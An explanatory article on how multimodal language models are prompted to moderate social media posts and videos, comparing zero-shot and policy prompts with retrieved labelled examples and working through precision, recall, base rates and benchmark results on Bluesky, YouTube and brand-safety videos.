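# Zero-shot prompting and retrieved examples in content moderation with large multimodal models

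## How a multimodal model is asked to judge a post

Content moderation means deciding what may stay up on an online platform, and on what terms. Human reviewers do part of this work and software does the rest, at first by matching keywords and later with classifiers, which are programs that learn from large numbers of posts people have already sorted. Large multimodal models, also called vision-language models, are pre-trained models that read text and images together and answer in text. An operator can use one for moderation without training it for the task. In zero-shot prompting, the operator describes what counts as a violation and asks for a verdict. The operator can also add earlier posts to the prompt, along with the verdicts people gave them. Researchers have compared these approaches on Bluesky posts, YouTube videos, hateful memes and short videos. Adding earlier posts sometimes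 improves the model's verdicts a lot, sometimes makes no difference, and sometimes makes them worse.

The running example is an invented post in which a user uploads a photo of a burnt, collapsed cake and writes, "This is a crime. Lock up whoever baked it." The post is a joke, and a reader needs both the photo and the words to get it.

### What a label is

A moderation label is the verdict that a reviewer or a program attaches to a post. Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, used only two labels for YouTube videos, harmful and harmless. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used nine harm labels from the social network Bluesky, including "rude", "threat" and "graphic-media", and added one for other unsafe content and one for posts that need no action. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) labels a post by whether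 the platform allows, restricts or removes it.

The right label depends on the platform's rules as well as on the post, and rules change. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, all related to hostility between men and women, and graded each one on a four-level risk scale. A policy change altered the correct label for 10,000 of them, though the posts themselves stayed the same. A model could understand the cake post perfectly and still not know what Xiaohongshu's or Bluesky's rules require. The methods below are different ways of conveying those rules to the model.

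### From picture and words to a verdict

Inside the model, the picture and the words end up in the same form. *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection* (Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024) tests LLaVA-1.5, a typical open model of this kind, on memes. In LLaVA-1.5, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts those into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture, post text and instructions as one sequence and produces its answer piece by piece.

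In a simpler arrangement, a separate program writes a caption for the image and passes it to a text-only model. Bonagiri and colleagues tried both arrangements. For the cake, "a burnt cake on a plate" would probably be enough. But if the caption leaves out what makes a picture harmful, the language model cannot recover it. Video needs more preparation. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) took the first minute of each video, extracted the frames where the shot changes, transcribed the speech, and gave the model all of this with the title and thumbnail.

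Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, who work at Meta, write the whole input as a prompt q made of three parts joined end to end: the instruction, the policy and the content. Given q, the model assigns a probability to each possible label, and the post counts as a violation when

P(violation | q) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator sets. The probability is available because a language model scores every candidate for the next word before it produces one. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, asked yes-or-no questions and took the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

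A threshold of 0.5 can miss content that the model should flag. When Wang and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B whether images showed injuries bad enough to mean imminent death, a large share of the images that did show such injuries scored below 0.5. They attribute the low scores to training that made the model treat such content as improbable regardless of the image. As part of their remedy, they asked the same question without the image and took the difference between the two scores. Liu and colleagues found another problem with models that write out their reasoning first. The reasoning usually contains the conclusion already, so the probability of the final label tends to be close to 0 or 1 and hardly separates sure cases from doubtful ones. To address this, they sampled several lines of reasoning per post and averaged the results.

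Many studies use only the model's answer, not the probabilities. Majumdar and colleagues had the model return a label code and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Levi and colleagues turned each rule into a question (such as whether the video features alcohol), required a "YES" or "NO" to each, and combined the answers using fixed logic.

### Three prompts under one name

Zero-shot prompting means giving the model instructions and asking it for a label, without labelled examples or further training. The definition doesn't limit the instructions, so papers use "zero-shot" for prompts that have very little in common.

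The simplest prompts ask for a label without defining it. Bonagiri and colleagues told the model to "classify YouTube videos as Harmful or Harmless", gave it the title, and asked for one word. With this prompt, the model would have to rely entirely on its training for what "harmful" means when judging the cake post.

A richer prompt defines the labels. Rizwan and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that adds a one-line definition of each label, and called both zero-shot. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) also uses the term for a prompt that defines hate and explains how to weigh the picture against the text. Definitions can help or mislead. The Bluesky experiments define "rude" in one sentence that covers disrespectful comments without constructive purpose. "Lock up whoever baked it" arguably fits that definition, since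 it could be read as disrespectful and isn't constructive.

The longest kind of prompt, the policy prompt, includes the platform's written rules as well as the names of the labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a new way of running moderation, in which the operator changes the rules by editing the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues count 242 words in Bluesky's label descriptions, 3,014 in its whole policy, and 26,298 in Meta's. Under one exception in Bluesky's policy, crude or impolite language does not count as rude when it is exaggeration about an object or a situation and attacks no specific person. With that exception in the prompt, there is a good case for leaving the cake post up. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' rules, so the researchers pieced this part of the policy together from its transparency report and the documentation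 of Hive, the commercial image classifier it uses.

Wang and colleagues use "zero-shot" for judging images against a whole list of safety rules, while Levi and colleagues use it for asking about each rule separately. The meaning can also vary within a single paper, as it does in the zero-shot prompts listed in the appendix of Bonagiri and colleagues. The text-only prompts just ask a question, while the one that gives GPT-4o-mini the image also states that gambling, weapons and clickbait count as harmful. The prompt for OpenFlamingo, an open model, contains eight image descriptions with their labels, so it is not zero-shot by the usual definition. A finding that examples beat zero-shot prompting is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of prompt was the baseline.

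### Adding earlier cases

A demonstration is a labelled example placed in the prompt before the post to be judged. When a model learns a task from demonstrations without any change to its parameters (the numbers set by training), researchers call it in-context learning, or few-shot prompting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, compares instructions alone with instructions plus just three labelled memes. Majumdar and colleagues liken using rules to civil law, which relies on codes, and using examples to common law, which relies on earlier rulings.

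A retrieved demonstration is one that the system picks for each post because it resembles that post. Qin, Chen and colleagues, in *What Factors Affect Multi-Modal In-Context Learning?*, a 2024 conference paper on image tasks in general, break the process into parts that also fit moderation:

1. Run every labelled post in the store through an encoder. The encoder returns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the post, built so that posts with similar content lie close together. The one that Majumdar and colleagues used takes text and image jointly and returns 2,048 numbers. This step happens in advance.
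2. Run the new post through the same encoder.
3. Compare the new embedding with every stored one and rank the stored posts by similarity.
4. Put the top K posts into the prompt with their labels. Order can matter, and Bonagiri and colleagues placed the most similar example last, right before the new post.
5. Ask for the verdict on the new post, in the same format as the labels above it.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

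cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the new post and d is that of a stored one. The product q · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1. For example, with two-number embeddings and q = (3, 4), a stored post at (6, 8) scores 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, one at (4, 3) scores 24 / 25 = 0.96, and one at (4, −3) scores 0. The embedding (6, 8) scores 1 even though it is twice as long as q, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

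The choice of similarity measure can substantially affect results. When Qin and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with straight-line distance, Gemini-Pro's average score across four kinds of task fell from 68.2 to 54.0. The two measures rank posts identically when all embeddings have the same length, so the drop presumably came from differences in length that had little to do with content. None of the four kinds of task was moderation, though one was image classification.

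The encoder also matters. Qin and colleagues got the best average results with one that embeds text and image jointly, but a text-only encoder also worked well for classification. They noticed that the joint encoder often favoured similar-looking images over similar text. For the cake post, an encoder that relies on the image would retrieve other pictures of cakes, while a text-only encoder would retrieve posts demanding that somebody go to prison, some of them labelled "threat".

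Suppose the encoder is a joint one and K is 3. The nearest stored post, at 0.91, is a sunken pie with the line "my brother should be banned from the kitchen", which reviewers had marked acceptable. Next, at 0.88, comes a lopsided birthday cake and the words "you are too stupid to own an oven", addressed to a named user and marked rude. Then a bowl of grey soup captioned "call the police", at 0.85, marked acceptable. All three go into the prompt, and the cake post follows. The model now has something that no definition gave it, namely evidence that this platform tolerates jokes about bad cooking. It also has a rude post that closely resembles the one under review, and nothing in the ranking marks what set that post apart, which is that it insults somebody in particular. The model has to work that out from the content. (A neighbour vote would leave the model out at this stage and count the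 labels, two to one in favour of the cake.)

### Which cases to show

Majumdar and colleagues compared three ways to choose examples, all drawing on posts that Bluesky had already moderated plus a pool of safe ones. For random selection, they drew ten posts per label. For prototypical selection, they averaged the embeddings of all posts with a given label and took the ten posts closest to that average, so the prompt included the most typical threats, the most typical nudity and so on. Prototypical examples are the same for every post under review, so the operator can prepare them once. Only the third method, which they call contextual, gives each post its own examples, by selecting those most similar to it.

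Studies select the "most similar" posts in different ways. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, gave the model the five nearest posts regardless of label. Majumdar and colleagues used the ten nearest posts within each label. With the first method, the cake post might be accompanied only by harmless posts about food. With the second, it is accompanied by the ten most similar posts from each of nine kinds of harm, such as threats and rudeness, and the ten most similar safe posts. Because the prompts differ so much, results from one method may not carry over to the other.

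A prompt can also combine rules and examples, though prompts often don't. Majumdar and colleagues cut the policy down to label definitions whenever they used examples, because a long policy and dozens of posts with images would not both fit. Their comparison is therefore between the full policy and short definitions plus examples, and it doesn't show how the full policy and examples would perform together. Mazzoni and Failla tested rules alone, past cases alone, and both together. Their models, called System One models, return a choice or a probability instead of generating text. The models accept only text, so the images in the Bluesky posts first had to be converted into written descriptions.

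### How this differs from fine-tuning

However demonstrations are selected, they leave the model's parameters unchanged and affect only the verdict on the current post. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by continuing the model's training on labelled posts. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the whole model learns to map posts directly to policy labels. This method reaches high accuracy given enough labels, but a new policy requires retraining. With retrieval, the operator corrects a label in the store and the next prompt reflects the change.

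Liu and colleagues report that expert reviewers at Meta, once trained, produce a few hundred labels per week, and that going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months. This delay is a large part of why methods that need few or no labels are appealing. It also limits retrieval, since a store can only return cases that somebody has judged.

### Scoring the verdicts

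To test any of these methods, researchers compare the model's verdicts with those of human reviewers. The standard measures are these:

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are violations.
- Recall is the share of violations that the model flags.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it stays close to whichever is lower.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts, flags and passes alike, that are correct.
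- AUC (or AUROC) is the chance that a randomly drawn violation gets a higher score from the model than a randomly drawn acceptable post. A value of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking.

A system that flags too much can get a much higher F1 than one that misses most violations. On randomly drawn posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that everything Bluesky's own moderation system flagged was a violation, a precision of 100 percent, but that it caught only 12 percent of the violations, and its F1 was 22 percent. Google's Perspective API, which rates text for toxicity, had a recall of 98 percent, a precision of 50 percent and an F1 of 66 percent on the YouTube titles of Bonagiri and colleagues. Half of those videos were harmful, so a program that flagged every one would get an F1 of 67 percent.

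Some papers report macro F1, the average of the separate F1 scores for violations and acceptable posts. This helps reveal when a model gives every post the same answer. In tests by Rizwan and colleagues, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, prompted with only the question, scored 50 percent accuracy and 33.3 percent macro F1 on a set of memes, half of which were hateful. A model that gave every meme the same answer would get the same scores.

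Unlike accuracy and F1, AUC needs no threshold. Mazzoni and Failla explain that accuracy and F1 describe performance at one threshold, while AUC measures how well the scores separate harmful from harmless posts across all thresholds. A method can raise F1 just by making the model flag posts more or less often, without separating the two kinds of post any better, and AUC would not rise. Measuring this separation requires the model to return scores. If it returns only a label, AUC reduces to the average of the share of violations caught and the share of acceptable posts passed. On a test set split evenly between violations and acceptable posts, that average equals accuracy.

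Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all posts that break the rules. Suppose 24 of 1,000 posts are violations, and a model catches 22 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 976, or about 49 posts. Only 22 of its 71 flags are correct, a precision of 0.31. If half of the 1,000 posts were violations, the same model, with the same rates of catching and wrongly flagging, would flag about 458 posts correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of about 0.95.

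| | 24 violations in 1,000 | 500 violations in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 22 | 458 |
| Acceptable posts wrongly flagged | 49 | 25 |
| Precision | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The same model is wrong on more than two-thirds of its flags in the first set and on one in twenty in the second. Accuracy does not reveal the high share of wrong flags in the first set, where a program that never flags anything would score 97.6 percent, higher than the model.

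The first column is realistic. Reviewers judged 2.7 percent of the random Bluesky posts unsafe. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4, an open model, prototypical examples, it reached a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.31 on these posts. The YouTube test set and the meme sample resemble the second column, with violations making up half. Precision and F1 can't be compared between the two kinds of test.

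Because nearly all posts in an ordinary stream are harmless, over-flagging (marking as violations posts that human reviewers judge acceptable) lowers precision much more than missing violations does. If the model in the first column caught the two violations it missed, its precision would rise from 0.31 to 0.33. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of acceptable posts instead of 5, its precision would rise to 0.69.

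## Zero-shot results on Bluesky posts and brand-safety videos

The performance of zero-shot prompting depends heavily on the mix of posts, so a useful test has to separate ordinary posts from likely violations. Majumdar and colleagues built such a test, ModerationBench, from Bluesky, which publishes its users' posts and its own moderation labels as open data streams. They collected 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million labels between March and December 2025, then drew four sets of about 1,000 posts each.

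### Four sets of posts

The researchers drew the random set from all posts, taking the same number from each month. For the moderated set, they sampled posts that the Bluesky Moderation Service had labelled, spread evenly across its nine harm labels. Bluesky runs this service itself, using automatic image classification and human moderators.

The near-moderated set is meant to contain harm that the service missed. For each moderated post, the researchers searched 40 million other posts for the most similar one without a label, using cosine similarity between embeddings. The safe set comes from verified accounts of news media, universities, science groups, governments and charities.

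| Set | Judged unsafe by annotators | Labelled by Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Moderated | 83.7% | 100% |
| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 0% (by design) |
| Safe | 0% | 0% |

Two of the researchers judged every post separately, and a third settled most of the disagreements. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

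κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts on which the two agreed, and p_e is the share expected by chance. They initially disagreed on 314 of roughly 4,000 posts, so p_o is about 0.92. About 30 percent of all posts were unsafe, so p_e is about 0.58. This gives a kappa of 0.81, which is consistent with the reported 0.813 and is conventionally considered strong agreement.

Annotator agreement is weaker on the random set, where it matters most. The two annotators disagreed about 31 posts in that set, and only 27 were finally labeled unsafe. Even if both had flagged all 27 from the start, kappa on that set alone would be about 0.62. None of the annotators was a professional moderator, which the researchers list as a limitation.

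### Longer prompts, fewer flags

Majumdar and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt. The shortest has only the label descriptions. The second adds the rationale, meaning Bluesky's community guidelines with their principles and protected kinds of speech. The third adds detailed rules instead of the rationale, and the fourth includes everything, 177 rules in all.

With label descriptions alone, the models flagged far more random posts than the annotators did. The detailed rules reduced flagging in every model, roughly halving the rates, and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. The rationale reduced flagging in most models, but not in Gemma 3 or Mistral Small 3.2. Adding the rationale to the detailed rules made some models flag slightly more than they did with the rules alone.

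The exceptions in the detailed rules are the most plausible cause of the drop, though Majumdar and colleagues did not test them separately. A one-line description such as "rude or impolite" doesn't limit what counts as rude. The detailed rules for "rude", "threat" and "intolerance" mostly list what doesn't count: exaggeration, dark humour and harsh political criticism. One of these exceptions would exempt the cake post. For the sexual and graphic labels, the detailed rules mostly list what counts as a violation, which should not make a model more lenient.

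Gemma 4 gave 95 percent of the random posts the same verdict under all four prompts, and Qwen3.5, another open model, did so for 96 percent. But because only about 1 post in 40 is unsafe, changing a few percent of the verdicts can substantially affect precision and F1. With the full policy, Gemma 4 flagged 38 random posts, 16 of them correctly. Another 20 wrong flags, or 2 percent of the set, would have lowered its precision from 0.42 to 0.28 and its F1 from 0.52 to 0.39.

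This may not mean that the models enforce Bluesky's policy better, because the same team wrote the annotators' guidelines and compiled the detailed rules, with Claude Sonnet drafting policy points from the documentation. The guidelines also treat humour and untargeted strong language as safe, so the longer prompt gave the models some of these annotators' criteria. That is a legitimate use of a policy prompt, and it shows that models follow written exceptions, but Bluesky's moderators may not apply the same ones.

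The extra text slows processing and raises costs, but judging the whole benchmark remains fairly cheap. On posts with text and an image, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and 61 with label descriptions only. The cost of judging the whole benchmark rose from $17 to $63 for GPT-5.6 Terra and from $26 to $41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For Gemini, the full policy cost less than either partial policy because the model needed less reasoning to reach a verdict.

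### Results under the full policy

The published precision, recall and flagging rates are enough to work out how many random posts each system got right and wrong:

| Random posts | Flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Violations missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29 | 16 | 13 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 38 | 16 | 22 | 8 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 34 | 15 | 19 | 9 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45 | 14 | 31 | 10 | 0.41 |
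| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 0.22 |

The four models differ little in what they catch and a good deal in what they wrongly flag. GPT-5.6 found two violations fewer than Gemini 3.5 and made more than twice as many wrong flags. (The researchers also replaced the long policy with labelled examples, and Gemini's best F1 that way was nearly the same, 0.59.)

Bluesky's system makes the opposite trade-off, in large part because of its design. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026), an audit by the same group, found that software applies the labels for sexual and graphic images within seconds, while "rude" takes a median of 8.4 days, a delay the audit attributes to human review. Moderators mostly look at reported posts. Of the 27 unsafe posts in the audit's random sample, 10 were of a kind the software is meant to catch, and it caught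 6. The other 17 had no labels.

All four models scored an F1 of 0.92 on the moderated set. This score isn't informative, because 83.7 percent of the posts were unsafe and a program that flagged every post would score 0.91.

The near-moderated set is a better test, since flagging everything there would give an F1 of only 0.51. Gemini 3.5 reached 0.83, Gemma 4 0.81, GPT-5.6 0.79 and Qwen3.5 0.77, with recalls between 0.84 and 0.88. Bluesky scored zero only because the set was limited to posts it had not labelled. A model with a written policy can therefore find several hundred violations that a working moderation system left up, although one flag in four or five is wrong.

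Singh and colleagues studied why such posts go unflagged. They took 336 labelled posts with a single image, found a similar unlabelled post for each, and ran these unlabelled posts through Bluesky's published rules. Among the posts that neither the rules nor the live system flagged, annotators judged 36 unsafe. In 22 of these, the image classifier had detected something relevant but scored it below Bluesky's fixed threshold. In the other 14, it gave high scores to categories that Bluesky's rules don't use. A multimodal model with a policy prompt has no such list of fixed cut-offs, which may be why it does well on these posts.

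None of the four models flagged any of the safe posts, but these came from official accounts, which rarely swear, joke about violence or insult anyone. The wrong flags on random posts are better evidence of how the models treat ordinary users.

### How much 24 posts can show

Majumdar and colleagues give the share of unsafe random posts as 2.7 percent in one place and 2.4 percent in another. The 2.4 percent figure applies to the models' results, because their recalls of 0.67, 0.62 and 0.58 fit 16, 15 and 14 out of 24 unsafe posts, and no counts out of 27 would give all three. The flagging rates fit a total of 988 posts rather than 1,000.

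The difference is probably due to video. *ModerationBench* includes video posts, according to its dataset card, but the researchers tested the models on text and images only. Dropping 12 videos from the random set would account for the difference. Bluesky's system had labelled 6 of the 27 unsafe posts in the full set but only 3 of the 24 in the tested set, so it had caught all three of the missing unsafe posts. On the full set, its F1 would be 0.36 instead of 0.22. Gemini's would be between 0.57 and 0.64, depending on how it judged those three posts and assuming it wrongly flagged none of the other nine missing posts. Gemini's score would still be clearly higher, but no longer "nearly triple" that of Bluesky's system, as the researchers describe it.

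A recall of 16 in 24 is also uncertain in itself, because a different random sample would have contained different violations. One standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, a range of true recalls that are reasonably compatible with the observed one:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed recall, n is the number of unsafe posts, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 16/24 and n = 24, the formula gives 0.64 ± 0.18, which is a range of 0.47 to 0.82. Gemini 3.5 and Gemma 4 might therefore catch anywhere from just under half to just over four-fifths of all violations on Bluesky.

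The range is 0.04 to 0.31 for Bluesky's 3 in 24 and 0.11 to 0.41 for 6 in 27. Neither overlaps with Gemini's range, which is solid evidence that the best models catch more than the deployed system. The evidence for ranking the models by recall is weak, since one post moves recall by 4 points and only two posts separate the best model from the worst. Wrong flags are a firmer basis for comparison because the set contains 964 acceptable posts. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Gemini's 13 wrong flags and GPT-5.6's 31, but it could explain the gap between Gemini's 13 and Gemma's 22.

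A larger sample would narrow the range. With 1,000 unsafe posts, the same recall would have a range of 0.64 to 0.70, but at a base rate of 2.4 percent, finding that many would require labeling about 41,000 random posts.

### Why safety models did worse

Several companies offer smaller models fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. Majumdar and colleagues tested two, Llama Guard 4 from Meta and Shieldstral from Mistral, against general-purpose models from the same companies.

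| | Random posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky policy | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky policy | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky policy | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 7.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2, Bluesky policy | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1.6% |

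Llama Guard 4 flagged more acceptable posts than Llama 4 Scout and caught fewer violations, largely because it is meant for conversations with a chatbot. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes it as a model for "detecting problematic prompts and responses", and one of its categories covers attempts to abuse a code interpreter. A chatbot's filter doesn't need to catch rudeness between users. Adding Bluesky's policy to the prompt helped, but the model still let through targeted insults and treated some nudity as harmless because it wasn't explicit, even though the policy covered both. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on one fixed set of categories makes a model hard to steer with a prompt.

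That is probably right, but model size may also play a part. NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025) describes the model as Llama 4 Scout with some components removed before Meta trained it for safety. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

Shieldstral is a different case, because its makers trained it to accept new policies. It caught 23 of the 24 violations but also flagged a third of all random posts. Majumdar and colleagues call Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters, its base model. But Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) state in *Shieldstral* that they built it on Ministral-3B, which has 3 billion. In their own tests on unfamiliar categories, Ministral-3B flagged nothing before safety training. Shieldstral therefore did worse than a model eight times its size, but it remains unclear whether safety training made it worse than its own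 base model.

The way the two teams trained and used the model likely contributed to the over-flagging. Shieldstral answers one yes-or-no question at a time, so Majumdar and colleagues asked ten questions per post, one for each harm label, and counted the post as unsafe if any score passed 0.5. Under this rule, if each question wrongly got a "yes" for 4 percent of acceptable posts, and the errors were independent, about 34 percent of acceptable posts would be flagged. Calvi and colleagues also paired their visual-safety training data with instructions to apply a strict standard, so that the model would catch subtle harm. They trained it with a short task description in the field where Majumdar and colleagues put the whole Bluesky policy. A higher threshold might have removed many of the wrong flags, but the published scores are only for the default threshold.

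Safety training can also improve how a model follows a policy. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a multimodal safety model trained with varying sets of active rules, so it had to learn when a risk falls outside them. Its accuracy was 0.74 on tests with changing policies, compared with 0.65 for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. Llama Guard 4's weakness on Bluesky seems to come from what it was trained to detect, and a safety model trained on exceptions as well as harms might do much better.

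### What counts as rude

All these scores depend on the annotators' verdicts being correct, which is doubtful for the label "rude". Singh and colleagues checked 112 posts that Bluesky had labelled rude, and the annotators judged only 51 percent of them unsafe, compared with 100 percent of posts labelled "porn". Nearly all the rude posts were replies that the annotators read without the thread above them. Most of the posts labelled as threats were also replies, yet the annotators upheld 89 percent of those. Judging rudeness may require more of the conversation than judging a threat, or people may disagree about what counts as rude.

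The models drew it in different places as well. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 the same full policy, a common disagreement was that Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen passed it. One such post called a politician a series of crude names. Gemma cited the rule against repeated personal attacks, and Qwen cited the one that allows harsh political criticism. Both rules are in the policy. (The models picked their quotations after giving the verdict, so the quotations show how a verdict can be defended and may not show what caused it.)

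Two of the researchers then independently chose which verdict was better, with "both" and "neither" also allowed. They had worked with the policy for months and had helped write the guidelines for applying it, but on posts that one model labeled rude and the other safe, they chose the same option only 40 percent of the time.

So a rudeness flag that is counted as wrong often rests on a defensible reading of the policy that the annotators didn't share. More detailed rules reduce this problem but don't remove it, because people then disagree about which rule applies. Even with Bluesky's exception in the prompt, the cake post could reasonably be labeled either way, since a burnt cake is an object but "whoever baked it" is a person. A precision of 0.55 on random posts may therefore understate how sensible Gemini's flags are. A much higher score would partly measure how well a model had guessed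 the habits of two or three annotators.

### Brand-safety videos against professional reviewers

Advertisers pay to keep their ads away from certain content. Checking videos for this purpose is called brand safety, which is easier to define than rudeness. Levi and colleagues, who work at the brand-safety company Zefr, tested six models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in a dozen languages. They used a third of the videos to test for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, a third for death, injury and military conflict, and a third for children's content, which isn't harmful but is off limits to alcohol brands. Professional reviewers had labelled 823 of the videos as belonging to the category being tested.

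| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |

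The human reviewers were clearly better than the models, although the comparison somewhat favours the humans. Their score measures how far a senior colleague agreed with them when checking a sample of their work, while the models' scores measure agreement with labels from those same reviewers. In one case, a reviewer marked a clip of the fictional serial killer Dexter as free of death and injury. Every model correctly marked it as death and injury, and the senior reviewer corrected the label.

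Much of the gap between the model families comes from videos with death, injury or conflict, of which GPT-4o caught only 64 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 95 percent. Gemini received the video file itself, while GPT-4o received still frames. When Levi and colleagues removed the visual material, leaving only text and transcript, Gemini's F1 in this category fell from 0.91 to 0.79, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 0.76 to 0.77. Images accounted for $381 of GPT-4o's $419 cost but did not improve its overall F1. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the contrast is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a model can accept images without performing better.

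Several errors look like word association. All six models marked a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Two also marked a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer" as drug content, and the Gemini models marked a video about sex toys as children's content. The prompt phrased each rule as a specific question, so these errors probably came from misinterpreting the videos rather than from unclear rules.

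Human review cost about 65 cents per video, while Flash-Lite cost less than 2 cents. Levi and colleagues suggest having people review only the videos that a model flags. Flash-Lite flagged about 60 percent of the videos in this test set, so this approach would cut the total cost by a little over a third. The savings would be much larger where few videos are risky.

The best model would also change if violations were rare. Based on the table, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 23 percent of the acceptable videos and GPT-4o about 6 percent. If both kept these rates on a stream with 24 violations per 1,000 videos, the same rate as on Bluesky, Gemini's precision would be about 0.10 and GPT-4o's about 0.24, and GPT-4o's F1 would be roughly twice Gemini's. Acceptable videos in an ordinary stream are probably easier to recognise than those in this test, so both models should have higher precision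 and F1 in practice.

### Open-weight models on three text labels

An operator who doesn't want to send users' posts to an outside company can run an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models are good enough to apply Bluesky's "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" labels. They compared three models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card with GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The posts were in English and text only, with no replies. For each label, the researchers gathered at least 520 posts that Bluesky's moderators had labelled and added random unlabelled posts. The prompt contained only Bluesky's one-sentence description of the label and asked for "yes" or "no".

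On posts where Bluesky and both of the study's annotators agreed, the open models caught 81 to 97 percent of violations and correctly passed 91 to 100 percent of acceptable posts. The commercial models caught 72 to 98 percent of violations and correctly passed 93 to 99 percent of acceptable posts. No model was best on all three labels. For the "rude" label, the models agreed with Bluesky's labels on 84 to 91 percent of posts, and the humans agreed with one another on 83 to 92 percent.

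For the label "rude", the models caught 95 to 98 percent of violations but wrongly flagged 4 to 9 percent of acceptable posts. For "intolerant" and "threat", they wrongly flagged at most 2 percent, but all except GPT-5 and the open model gpt-oss-20b missed considerably more violations than for "rude". The abstract mistakenly reverses this pattern. A broad definition of rudeness makes models flag too much, as label descriptions alone did on ModerationBench.

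The conclusion that open models can perform about as well as commercial ones looks sound for this task, and it agrees with Gemma 4's results on posts with images. The high absolute numbers deserve more caution, because Chou and colleagues kept only posts on which all three human verdicts agreed. This removed the doubtful cases, which are common for "rude". They also left out replies, which made up 109 of the 112 rude posts in Singh and colleagues' sample.

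Content filters also complicate the commercial models' results. In the threat test, Microsoft's filter blocked 324 posts before they reached GPT-4o and 255 before they reached GPT-5. Chou and colleagues counted every blocked post as a "yes", so much of the commercial models' apparent skill at spotting threats comes from the filter. An operator using these models would get the same blocks, with no explanation of which rule a post had broken.

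Wrongly flagging posts for rudeness would matter most in practice. At the rate of violations found in random Bluesky posts, a model that catches 97 percent of violations and wrongly flags 6 percent of acceptable posts would have a precision of only 0.28, slightly below GPT-5.6's 0.31 on ModerationBench.

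## YouTube videos, where similar examples raised accuracy

In a study first posted in January 2025, Bonagiri and colleagues gave models both instructions and labelled videos similar to the one under review. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, judged 70 percent of YouTube videos correctly from the title and thumbnail, and 80 percent when the prompt also included 14 labelled videos. On Bluesky, however, the most similar examples lowered accuracy. Similarity may explain the gain on YouTube, but the study can't rule out simpler explanations.

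### Six kinds of harm, three kinds of labeller

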